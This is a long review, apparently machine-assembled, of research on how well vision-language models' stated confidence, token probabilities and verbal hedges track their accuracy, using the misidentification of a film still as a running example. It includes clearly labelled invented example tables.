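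However, o3 and o4-mini are the only two models of this kind in the comparison, and both come from OpenAI, which does not publish the details of their training. The paper says it cannot determine why they do better. Their training may also differ in some other way that affects how they handle pictures.

It is also unclear whether the advantage would carry over to naming films. Although reasoning can help a model find an error in a calculation, it can't provide a film title the model never learned. On WorldVQA, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL had an ECE only about four points lower than the Instruct version. Gemini 3 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, had an ECE of 44.0%. Neither o3 nor o4-mini is among the five models with published calibration results on WorldVQA.

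### Asking about the picture before the answer

In the two-stage prompt from *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, the model rates its description of the picture, then takes that rating into account when it scores its answer. The prompt is meant to make the model consider what it might have misread before it answers.

On problems such as maths and games, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL 72B's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.431 to 0.365, and the extra right answers account for about half of that fall. The 7B version's ECE fell less, from 0.467 to 0.424. Both models remained badly overconfident.

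The paper did not test the prompt on naming questions, where it might help less. A model can be rightly confident in its description of a sharp still without knowing the film, and this confidence could make it more confident in a wrong title. The prompt seems better suited to detecting that a model has misperceived an image than that it never learned the film.

### A model that is too cautious

Models can also be underconfident. After four models had answered the VMMU exam questions, Dang and colleagues asked each for its confidence.

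| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 96.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 93.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6% | 76.1% | 28.5% |
| o3 | 74.0% | 56.7% | 17.7% |

GPT-4.1's average of 96.8% matches the estimates from the other tests. The best-calibrated model, o3, was right much more often than its confidence suggested, and this underconfidence accounts for nearly all of its ECE. A user who kept only o3's high-confidence answers would probably throw away many correct ones.

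These were multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, geography and driving. A model can work through the options or guess with a reasonable chance of being right, but neither approach helps much with an unfamiliar film still. The result therefore does not show that o3 would be too cautious about naming films.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, but not whether the model is too confident or too cautious. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides an extreme example, though it uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was far too confident on 2,000 general questions about pictures, averaging 99.9% confidence but getting only 55.6% right, for an ECE of about 0.44. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M had almost the same ECE, 0.431, on a different test, where it was far too cautious.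 It got 92.2% right with confidence mostly between 37% and 63%.

### Larger models and other prompts

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models or different prompts solve the problem of overconfidence in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. They gave eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, questions about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Some questions ask which organ or abnormality is shown, which is similar to naming but with far fewer possible answers. The three question sets date from 2018 to 2021, before these models existed, so the questions could not have been chosen for being hard for them.

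The comparison of model sizes measured internal uncertainty as agreement among 20 sampled answers. Every model was overconfident. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy rose from 56% at 2 billion parameters to 65% at 32 billion, but confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Across 15 comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same family, with question types treated separately, calibration improved with size in eight and worsened in seven.

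Byun and colleagues also tested stated confidence. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its ECE averaged 0.243 on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and 0.419 on open-ended ones. The open-ended figure is similar to those of the better models on WorldVQA, even though nobody had filtered out the easy questions. This suggests that severe overconfidence does not depend on WorldVQA's removal of easy questions, although the medical models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

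No prompt consistently improved calibration. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and most other variations had no benefit or made it worse. Asking for several candidate answers was a partial exception, lowering the open-ended expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.356.

Correcting the numbers afterwards worked much better. Byun and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts each stated number into a more realistic one, a method called Platt scaling. This reduced the open-ended ECE to 0.042. As in ConfBench, the correction did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so AUROC for Qwen3-VL 8B stayed at 0.71 on open-ended questions and 0.60 on fixed-answer ones. Adding a second score for how far each answer was grounded in the image raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open-ended questions by about 10 points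 on average.

A film-identification service could apply the same kind of correction after testing a model on stills with known titles, but those stills would have to resemble the ones its users send. A correction fitted to a hard set such as WorldVQA would probably make the model's stated confidence too low for blockbusters, while one fitted to blockbusters would leave it too high for obscure films.

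## Whether confidence falls when the picture gets worse

People often post film stills that are dark, blurred or badly cropped. Researchers test how a worse picture affects a model's confidence by asking the same question after darkening the picture, blurring it, covering part of it or replacing it with a blank one. They then compare the fall in accuracy with the fall in confidence.

Suppose a model correctly names 80 of 100 sharp stills and states 80% confidence on average. On darkened copies of the same stills, it correctly names only 30. If its average confidence drops to about 30%, its stated confidence reflects how much it can make out. If its average stays at 78%, the model seemed well calibrated on the sharp stills only because its usual confidence happened to match how easy they were.

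Confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does. A model can usually get a banana's colour right without seeing the picture, so it can reasonably stay confident when the picture is removed. The question "Which film is this?" gives almost no clue to the answer, so without the picture, confidence in any title should drop close to zero. A model can also respond to a degraded picture by giving a vaguer answer or abstaining, and average confidence won't show either.

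### Food photographs in the dark

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* ran this test on two open models with about two billion parameters each. The models chose among four names for the dish in a photograph. Each of the 100 photographs had a clean version and 18 damaged ones, made with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and lost resolution, each at three strengths.

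Most of the damage to the photographs lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy only slightly. The model got at least 87% right in every condition except the darkest, which cut the photographs to 15% of their original brightness and added random noise.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, darkest | Fall in stated confidence | Fall in average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99% | 22% | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
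| SmolVLM | 97% | 42% | – | 9.7 points |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so Qwen2-VL did no better than chance in the dark, yet its stated confidence still averaged 87%. SmolVLM has no entry for stated confidence because it gave a usable number in only one of fifteen trial attempts.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The prompt included an example reply with a confidence of 85, and the paper acknowledges that the prompt may partly explain why the numbers hardly varied.

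Token probabilities did better under milder damage. Outside the darkest condition, their AUROC for Qwen2-VL ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, while the AUROC for its stated confidence was often near 0.5. The paper calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, but the evidence there is thin because Qwen2-VL made only one mistake in each. The AUROC of 0.92 on the clean photographs therefore means that one wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. Bootstrapping can't show how much the result would change with a different mistake, because every resample contains either copies of the same mistake or none.

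The conditions with more mistakes are better evidence, and they show the same pattern. Under the strongest glare, with 13 mistakes, AUROC was 0.91 for token probabilities and 0.69 for stated confidence. At the lowest resolution, with eight mistakes, the figures were 0.95 and 0.50. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less informative, with an AUROC not clearly above chance in several conditions. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) compared the methods on three other models and three sets of questions about pictures, and also found token probabilities and agreement among samples more reliable than stated confidence.

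In the darkest condition, token probabilities lost their advantage over stated confidence. Their AUROC was 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.54 for SmolVLM, and neither was clearly better than chance. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.68, although the model's average stated confidence had barely changed.

Correcting the stated confidence afterwards made calibration worse on the darkest pictures. On clean pictures, Qwen2-VL was slightly underconfident, stating about 90% confidence when it was right 99% of the time. A correction fitted to those pictures raised a stated 90% to about 99%. This brought expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero on clean pictures but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones. The paper recommends checking a picture's quality before the model sees it.

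### Larger models and open-ended answers

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. The researchers added noise, blur or compression to images at five strengths, asked open-ended questions and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. As the damage increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, most clearly on the hard questions. For example, GPT-4V reported a tag on a sheep's ear and stated 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

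In one of their examples, blur changed both the model's stated confidence and its answer. Claude named the Togetsukyo Bridge in a sharp photograph of Kyoto and stated 90% confidence. As the blur increased, it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", and eventually it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy. Its confidence never fell below 60%. That is too high for an answer on the wrong continent, but the earlier, vaguer answer had already reflected some of the lost information. "Kyoto" is easier to get right than the name of a bridge, so a model that gives only the city has some reason to stay confident. A test that required the bridge's name would mark "Kyoto" wrong, and the same confidence would then look excessive.

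The models sometimes abstained when the damage was severe. Borszukovszki and colleagues left these replies out when averaging accuracy and confidence, so the averages understate how much the models reacted to the damage. GPT-4V abstained most often on the hard questions and also had the lowest expected calibration error on them. The models were more likely to recognise heavy blur than noise, which they sometimes mistook for the dots of a pointillist painting. The main comparison used only 36 easy and 29 hard questions, so small differences between the models mean little.

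Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, told models to abstain when uncertain and found large gains in reliability on everyday photographs, with near-perfect results in several settings. The instruction did not make models reliable at classifying galaxies by shape, which Wang and Nalisnick attribute to a lack of specialised knowledge. If the same pattern holds for films, the instruction would help more with a blurred still from a famous film, which is more like the everyday photographs, than with a clear still from a film the model never learned, which is more like the galaxies.

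Token probabilities in larger models can also fail to fall when the picture gets worse. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the parts of a picture that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed nearly level. They averaged confidence over the whole response, including the reasoning, which may hide a drop in confidence on the few words that depend on the picture.

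### Pictures with more than one plausible answer

A sharp picture can still be ambiguous, and repeating the question doesn't always reveal this. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bag that a model calls a "pouch" in every sampled answer.

A common way to score such samples is semantic entropy. Researchers group answers that mean the same thing and calculate

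H = −Σₖ pₖ × ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten replies of "pouch" give an entropy of 0, which suggests no uncertainty at all. When Huy and colleagues altered the picture slightly, the answers came to include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". If ten answers split five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03.

A test of why repetition alone fails used deliberately misleading pictures about which Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, grouped by how strongly the model's internal representation of the picture already favoured particular words. Repeating the question produced varied answers only when the representation did not strongly favour particular words. When it did, the randomness in how the model picks its words made little difference, but small changes to the picture did produce varied answers.

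Visual semantic entropy alters only the picture, because rewording the question has a larger effect. In one comparison, rewording moved the combined representation of question and picture by 0.056 on average, against 0.012 for altering the picture. An answer that changes after rewording may only show that the model is sensitive to the wording. The method groups the answers by meaning, then measures how far apart the groups are, giving more weight to common answers. In the reported tests, it gave more reliable estimates than the alternatives across five models and five test sets.

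The distance measure would work less well for film titles. *Mockingjay – Part 1* and *Part 2* are close in meaning, so a model that switched between them might appear fairly certain, although one of the titles must be wrong.

### Comparing the real picture with a black one

A model can answer a question about a picture confidently, and even correctly, from the question's wording alone. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a black picture to train a confidence score that takes this into account.

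1. They give the model a question and a picture, and record its internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything.
2. They repeat this with a solid black picture of the same size.
3. The model answers the question with the real picture, and a judge model (a language model used for grading) marks the answer right or wrong.
4. They train a small probe to predict from the real-picture activations whether the answer is right. When it is right, they also penalise the probe unless it gives the real picture a higher score than the black one by a set margin.
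5. When the trained probe is in use, it needs only the real picture.

The penalty is max(0, γ − (p_real − p_black)), where γ is the margin and p_real and p_black are the probe's scores for the real picture and the black one. If the margin is 0.2 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. If the black picture's score is 0.4 instead, there is no penalty.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday pictures and tested them on 30,514 questions from seven datasets, including medical images and financial charts. The table gives averages over five open models.

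| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 38.0% | 0.56 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 27.5% | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on real pictures only | 9.3% | 0.77 |
| Probe trained with the black pictures too | 7.1% | 0.79 |

Comparing ECE is partly unfair to stated confidence, because the probes were trained on thousands of marked answers and the stated numbers had no such correction. AUROC is fairer because correcting the numbers usually doesn't change it. Most of the improvement came simply from using the activations. The black pictures added about two points of AUROC over a separately tuned probe, or about three over the same method with only the penalty removed.

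These results show that the activations contain information about likely errors that the stated confidence doesn't reflect, and that training with black pictures helps a probe extract it. They don't show whether stated confidence falls when the picture is black. The activations may differ simply because the model detects that one picture is black, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the difference is only indirect evidence that an answer depends on the picture.

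Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can try a crude version of the comparison. Someone could have sent Grok the text of the *Hunger Games* post with a black picture in place of the GIF. If Grok had still answered *Aftersun*, the title would probably have come from the text, such as the username. (Missing pictures can also be test items in their own right, with abstention as the right reply.)

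### Whether the number depends on the reasoning before it

Some models describe the picture and reason in writing before they state a confidence. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated confidence reflects that reasoning, mainly on mathematical problems with pictures. They used Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and versions trained with VL-Calibration, a method for improving stated confidence. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

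One experiment replaced the model's description of the picture, its reasoning or its answer, and left everything else unchanged. It then measured how much the model's probabilities for each confidence score changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the untrained 4B model, the change was 0.1 or less in about 40% of comparisons for descriptions, 18–23% for reasoning and 58–72% for answers. After the calibration training, these shares rose to 82–90% for descriptions, 34–48% for reasoning and 78–89% for answers.

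The figures for descriptions and reasoning are weak evidence of a fault. The replacements had to lead to the same answer, and the new descriptions had to fit the picture, so there was often no reason for confidence to change. The figures for answers are more troubling, because two different answers to a maths problem can't normally both be right.

Yang and colleagues also hid parts of the model's reasoning from the step that produces its stated confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it. They take this as evidence that the model hardly uses its reasoning when it states a confidence. But random gaps may make the reasoning look bad, which would lower confidence, while a model given no reasoning can still base its confidence on the picture and the answer.

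Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" made little difference to the confidence score either. They appeared in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the trained one's. The researchers asked for a score just before such a phrase and again after the sentence that followed, keeping the final answer fixed. The score moved by no more than two points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it didn't consistently fall for either. Confidence shouldn't fall every time, because a recheck can also confirm an answer, but readers can't assume that a model has lowered its score when it expresses doubt.

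In the most direct test, the researchers changed one visual detail in a good description, put one mistake into good reasoning, or replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The last column below shows the average drop in confidence, and the column before it shows how much higher confidence was when the reasoning was visible than when it was hidden.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Effect of visible reasoning | Fall after a planted error |
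|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.54 | +4.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 4B, calibration-trained | 0.116 | 0.76 | −1.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.56 | +7.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 8B, calibration-trained | 0.081 | 0.77 | −1.8 points | 6.5 points |

The −1.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. Errors in the description of the picture generally had the least effect on confidence. Some of the planted errors were hard to spot, but another model picked out the faulty version in 72–76% of a sample, so falls of five to eight points in confidence are small.

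Training made stated confidence much better by the usual measures but did not make it depend more on the written reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve this by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty. It could also be using the picture, which stayed visible throughout. For someone who wants to know a film's title, the picture would be a good basis for stated confidence, and possibly a better one than a persuasive paragraph about costumes and lighting. "Mirage" therefore seems too strong a word for confidence that separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76. That confidence is still a poor guide to whether the written reasoning is sound.

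### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that it is a category error to judge a sentence such as "I'm 95% sure" by its calibration. According to the paper, calibration is a suitable standard for measurements, such as the probabilities a classifier calculates, while confidence that a vision-language model expresses in words is testimony about what the model has seen, like a witness's statement.

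The paper proposes three standards for testimony. A model's confidence should respond to defeaters, meaning information that undermines its claim, and should be linked to the reasons it gives. Its statements should also be coherent across text and picture. A witness who says she recognised a man by a scar on his face should become less sure if she learns that his face was covered, but not merely because a lawyer asks "Are you certain?"

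Grok did badly by these standards in the *Aftersun* thread. It defended the title by citing a rave scene that wasn't in the clip, and it dropped a correction when another user disagreed. A calibration score would include each wrong title but not the reason Grok changed its answer.

The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with damaged pictures, challenges in text and pressure that gave no reason. Claude's confidence stayed near the maximum when the damage was mild. This is a fault only if accuracy fell too, and most of the damage in the food test barely affected accuracy. The paper describes Claude as overconfident, but 30 images are too few to show how large the problem is.

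Calibration matters because people use a model's stated confidence to decide when to check its answer. Suppose looking up a film title takes one minute and relying on a wrong title wastes ten. If the title has a probability p of being right, skipping the check wastes 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile when p is below 90%. If a model states 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the user will skip the check and lose four minutes on average, instead of the one minute it takes to check. Good reasons for the title don't fix this if the stated confidence is wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues similarly suggest sending low-confidence questions to a person before the model writes an answer.

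The claim of a category error would also rule out a widely accepted way of testing weather forecasts. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain can give reasons for that statement and revise it when challenged, but meteorologists still check whether it rains on about 70% of such days.

The testimony argument is stronger as a criticism of measuring calibration on one fixed set of pictures. Qwen2-VL's corrected confidence looked almost perfect on clean photographs but was badly wrong on dark ones. Measuring calibration separately at each level of damage would expose that failure without any theory of testimony. It would not expose a model that states the right confidence but cites a costume that isn't in the picture. That error matters a good deal to someone who believes the explanation, though little to someone who only wants to know whether to look up the title.

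## Whether verbose hedging reflects real uncertainty

Most people who post a still from a film don't ask for a confidence number, so they have to judge the answer by its wording. A hedge such as "this looks like" helps them only if the model uses it more often when it names the wrong film than when it names the right one.

The hedging studies in this section all used text questions, so they did not test uncertainty caused by a dark or badly cropped frame.

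### What a hedge can tell the reader about a still

The table gives invented examples of five forms of hedging over the sewer still.

| Form | Version that would fit any still | Version tied to this still |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening words | "This might be *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | "This is *Mockingjay*, but I can't tell Part 1 from Part 2." |
| Long description before the title | "The dark, tense atmosphere suggests *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | "Creatures attacking soldiers in a sewer suggest *Mockingjay – Part 2*." |
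| Several candidates | "It could be one of several thrillers." | "*Mockingjay – Part 2* or *The Descent*." |
| General disclaimer | "I can make mistakes, so please check." | – |
| Request for context | "Could you tell me more?" | "Do you have a frame that shows the man's face?" |

A reader can test whether a hedge is specific to an image by imagining it attached to a different still. "This might be" would fit any still, but "I can't tell Part 1 from Part 2" fits very few and gives the reader two films to look up. A request for a frame showing a face identifies the missing clue.

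A specific hedge can still be false, as when a model says a face is hidden but it is in plain view. A vague "might" can be informative if the model uses it only for titles it is unsure of, while a disclaimer that appears in every reply doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A single reply doesn't show whether a model hedges selectively, so researchers look at a large set of answers already marked right or wrong.

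### A hundred stills, half of them hedged

Suppose a model names a film for each of 100 stills. It hedges 50 of the titles and states the other 50 plainly.

| Wording | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 28 | 22 | 56% |
| Plain | 32 | 18 | 64% |

A reader learns little from the hedge. Someone who checked all 50 hedged titles would find 22 of the model's 40 mistakes, compared with about 20 from checking 50 titles at random. Treating unhedged titles as more confident than hedged ones gives an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

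Another model might also get 60 titles right, but hedge 15 of them and state the other 45 plainly. A reader who looked up its hedged titles would find 35 of the 40 mistakes, and its AUROC would be 0.81.

Even the small gap in the table could be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with plainly stated titles being anywhere from 27 percentage points more accurate than hedged ones to 11 points less accurate.

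The model's main fault may be that it states too many doubtful titles without a hedge. If readers take a hedge to mean a 55% chance of being correct and a plain title to mean 95%, the hedges match the model's accuracy almost exactly, but the plain titles are overconfident by 31 percentage points.

The overall figures can also hide differences in difficulty. Suppose that half of the stills come from famous films and half from obscure ones.

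| Films | Hedged titles right | Plain titles right |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 18 of 20 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Obscure | 10 of 30 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The totals are the same as before, but hedging makes no difference to accuracy among the famous films, and hedged titles are slightly more accurate among the obscure ones. The 8-point gap exists only because the model hedges somewhat more often on obscure films.

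### Turning wording into a probability

Researchers must convert hedges into probabilities before they can score them like numerical confidence, and they usually use a judge model to do this. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines the "decisiveness" of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to it based only on the reply. A film title stated without a hedge might score 1, and one introduced with "this could be" might score 0.5.

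Hedging scores depend a good deal on the choice of judge and instructions. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, inserted hedging phrases into 300 short answers and compared several judges' scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The best combination of judge and instructions had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. The scoring method from the 2024 study had a correlation of only 0.21, so small differences between models in that study deserve little weight.

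In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge with a small model trained on ratings from paid online workers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the small model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with 17 to 20 points for the 2024 method run on two GPT-5 models. However, the researchers kept fewer than 13,000 of their 50,000 ratings, dropping those far from the average for each level of confidence, so the test leaves out much of the disagreement among readers. The researchers acknowledge that one person could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% and another as 70%.

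A judge that recognises the film might also give an answer a low score because the title is wrong, regardless of the wording. Replacing every title with the same placeholder before scoring would prevent this.

These methods also miss some useful hedges. Yona and colleagues scored explicit phrases such as "I'm not sure" but excluded uncertainty that a reply conveys by offering alternatives, so their results provide little evidence about a reply such as "*Mockingjay – Part 2* or *The Descent*".

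### Faithful wording and correct answers

Researchers can compare a decisiveness score with the answer key, which tests calibration and discrimination. They can also compare it with the model's internal uncertainty, which tests faithfulness. For a reply that makes one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |d − c|

where d is the decisiveness of the wording and c is the model's internal confidence in the claim. To estimate c, Yona and colleagues asked the same question 20 more times and counted the share of answers that did not contradict the original one. The table applies the formula to invented replies about the sewer still.

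| Reply | Decisiveness | Repeats that don't contradict it | Faithfulness | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is *Aftersun*." | 1.00 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | Wrong |
| "This is *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | 1.00 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | Right |
| "This could be *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | 0.55 | 10 of 20 | 0.95 | Right |
| "This could be *Mockingjay – Part 2*." | 0.55 | 20 of 20 | 0.55 | Right |

The *Aftersun* reply is wrong but has a perfect score because its confident wording matches the model's consistent behaviour. A model that often made such mistakes would report its confidence faithfully but be badly calibrated. The last row shows the opposite fault, an unnecessary hedge on an answer the model gives every time.

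Faithfulness and calibration were only loosely related. Liu and colleagues correlated faithfulness with the expected calibration error (ECE) of each model's internal confidence, and the correlations for the 16 models ranged from −0.31 to 0.58. Where the correlation was positive, the model's wording tended to be more faithful on the tests where its internal confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

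Averaging faithfulness over many answers would give a score of 0.9 to a model that always sounds certain and has an average internal confidence of 90%, even though its wording never varies with its confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten levels of internal confidence and give each level equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, as does one that chooses its wording at random. The measure leaves out replies that give no answer.

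### Hedging with and without an instruction

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions, some about obscure people and things. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models didn't hedge at all, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. Their adjusted faithfulness scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge uncertain answers, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions, but most stayed below 0.60. The models now hedged, but they often qualified answers they gave consistently and left inconsistent ones unqualified.

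These models are now several generations old, but MetaFaith found similar results in a larger test. Liu and colleagues gave 16 models questions from ten datasets, on subjects such as science, mathematics and general knowledge. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with no instruction about uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts. The second range is slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best prompt for each model and dataset after seeing the scores. Different ways of asking for uncertainty worked about equally well.

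A more elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o mini's score on questions about obscure topics to 0.75, from 0.57 with a simple instruction. The prompt described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. With hedging examples but no such description, the model scored 0.68 to 0.69, so the examples probably account for most of the gain.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared hedges with the correct answers rather than with repeated samples. The table shows AUROC for some of their models on SimpleQA, a set of short, often obscure factual questions. The last column gives AUROC for the confidence number the model stated when asked.

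| Model | Hedging, no instruction | Hedging, with instruction | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The best way to ask for confidence evidently depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges separated right from wrong answers well when the prompt asked for them, while its numerical confidence ratings were no better than chance. For GPT-5 it was the other way round. A user who tells a model to hedge when unsure can't assume the hedges will be informative.

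Some of the improvement may come from abstentions rather than hedging. The AUROC figures count an abstention as zero confidence, so a model could score higher by saying "I don't know" more often. The ECE figures exclude abstentions, and Claude Sonnet 4's ECE still fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This suggests its wording improved too, although abstaining on the hardest questions would also reduce overconfidence in the remaining answers.

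Tao, Yeh and colleagues contrast their results with the 2024 finding that prompting does little. The newer models may simply follow the instruction better. The studies also measure different things, and a hedge can be a good sign of a wrong answer without matching how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

Tao and colleagues' comparison of 80 models gives the most favourable result for hedging. On multiple-choice exam questions, hedged wording scored by a judge model was better calibrated than stated numbers or token probabilities, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prompt asked for both hedged wording and a number, so the result is not evidence about hedges that models use without being asked.

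Part of the result was also an artefact of the scoring. Some small models ignored the instructions or gave no sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to score those replies as very uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong, which made the small models' hedging look more informative than it was. The models' uncertainty estimates were more reliable in subjects that call for reasoning, such as mathematics, than in those that depend on knowledge, such as history. Naming a film depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

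### Whether "probably" differs from "possibly"

A model might use hedging words consistently but differently from people. If it wrote "possibly" only when nine in ten repeated answers agreed, a user could learn what the word meant for that model. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models across 11 datasets.

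They told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it. They grouped sentences without a hedge separately.

Different phrases went with similar levels of confidence. The researchers measured the spread in confidence between phrases within each dataset as a fraction of the average, and the results ranged from 0.08 for two recent Gemini models to 0.29 for a small Llama model. If a model's phrases averaged 80% confidence, a spread of 0.08 would mean they typically differed from that average by only about 6 points. The models' internal confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 on each dataset, so the phrases were not similar simply because the models were always confident.

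Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. One small Qwen model was an exception, with a correlation of 0.78 even without unhedged sentences. For most of these models, then, whether a reply hedges at all is a better guide to uncertainty than which hedge it uses.

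The same phrase also meant different things on different tests. When researchers predicted a model's confidence from the phrase it used, they were off by 8 to 16 points on average if they had learned the phrase's meaning from the same dataset, and by 12 to 29 points if they had learned it from another. A user who has learned what "probably" means in a model's trivia answers can't rely on that meaning for film stills.

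An elaborate prompt like MetaFaith's reduced the spread between phrases for all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on, including from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This kind of prompt can make wording more faithful by human standards while making individual phrases harder to tell apart.

Poor hedging could mean that a model has no usable estimate of its uncertainty, or that it is bad at putting one into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only word choice by giving nine models the probabilities. Each model read 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood and picked one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

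The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same estimates again. But a model might use a stronger phrase for a less likely event, even when it was given the most likely value and didn't have to work it out. The setting also affected the wording, so a model could describe the chance of a flood differently from the same chance of enjoying a restaurant.

This suggests that models would hedge imperfectly even with a good estimate of their own uncertainty. However, six of the nine were small open models, and the scoring penalised models that used only a few of the phrases. Describing a flood forecast is also a different task from expressing doubt about one's own answer.

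### When an uncertain model writes more

A long reply can be a sign that the model has no good answer, even though it may seem careful. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to human hesitation. They define it as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information when the prompt asked for a concise one.

Researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. The prompt asked for a single phrase if possible, and any answer longer than three tokens counted as verbose. Even so, GPT-4o gave verbose answers to 29% of the questions on average, ranging from 15% on general exam questions to 50% on questions about books and film scripts.

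The researchers sorted the extra words into types, most of which have counterparts in replies about film stills. Some answers were vague, such as "It is very large" when the question asked for the size of a dataset. Some listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about costumes that were bunnies. Others repeated the question, added details or used unnecessary formatting.

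Verbose answers were less accurate on average in all five sets. The table shows the average share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the models' replies.

| Questions | Concise answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Facts spread over long documents | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| A fact buried among 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% |
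| General exam questions | 65.8% | 53.1% |

The gap is more striking because this way of scoring favours long answers, which have more chances to include the right words. But on the questions about books and film scripts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 9 points higher when it was verbose.

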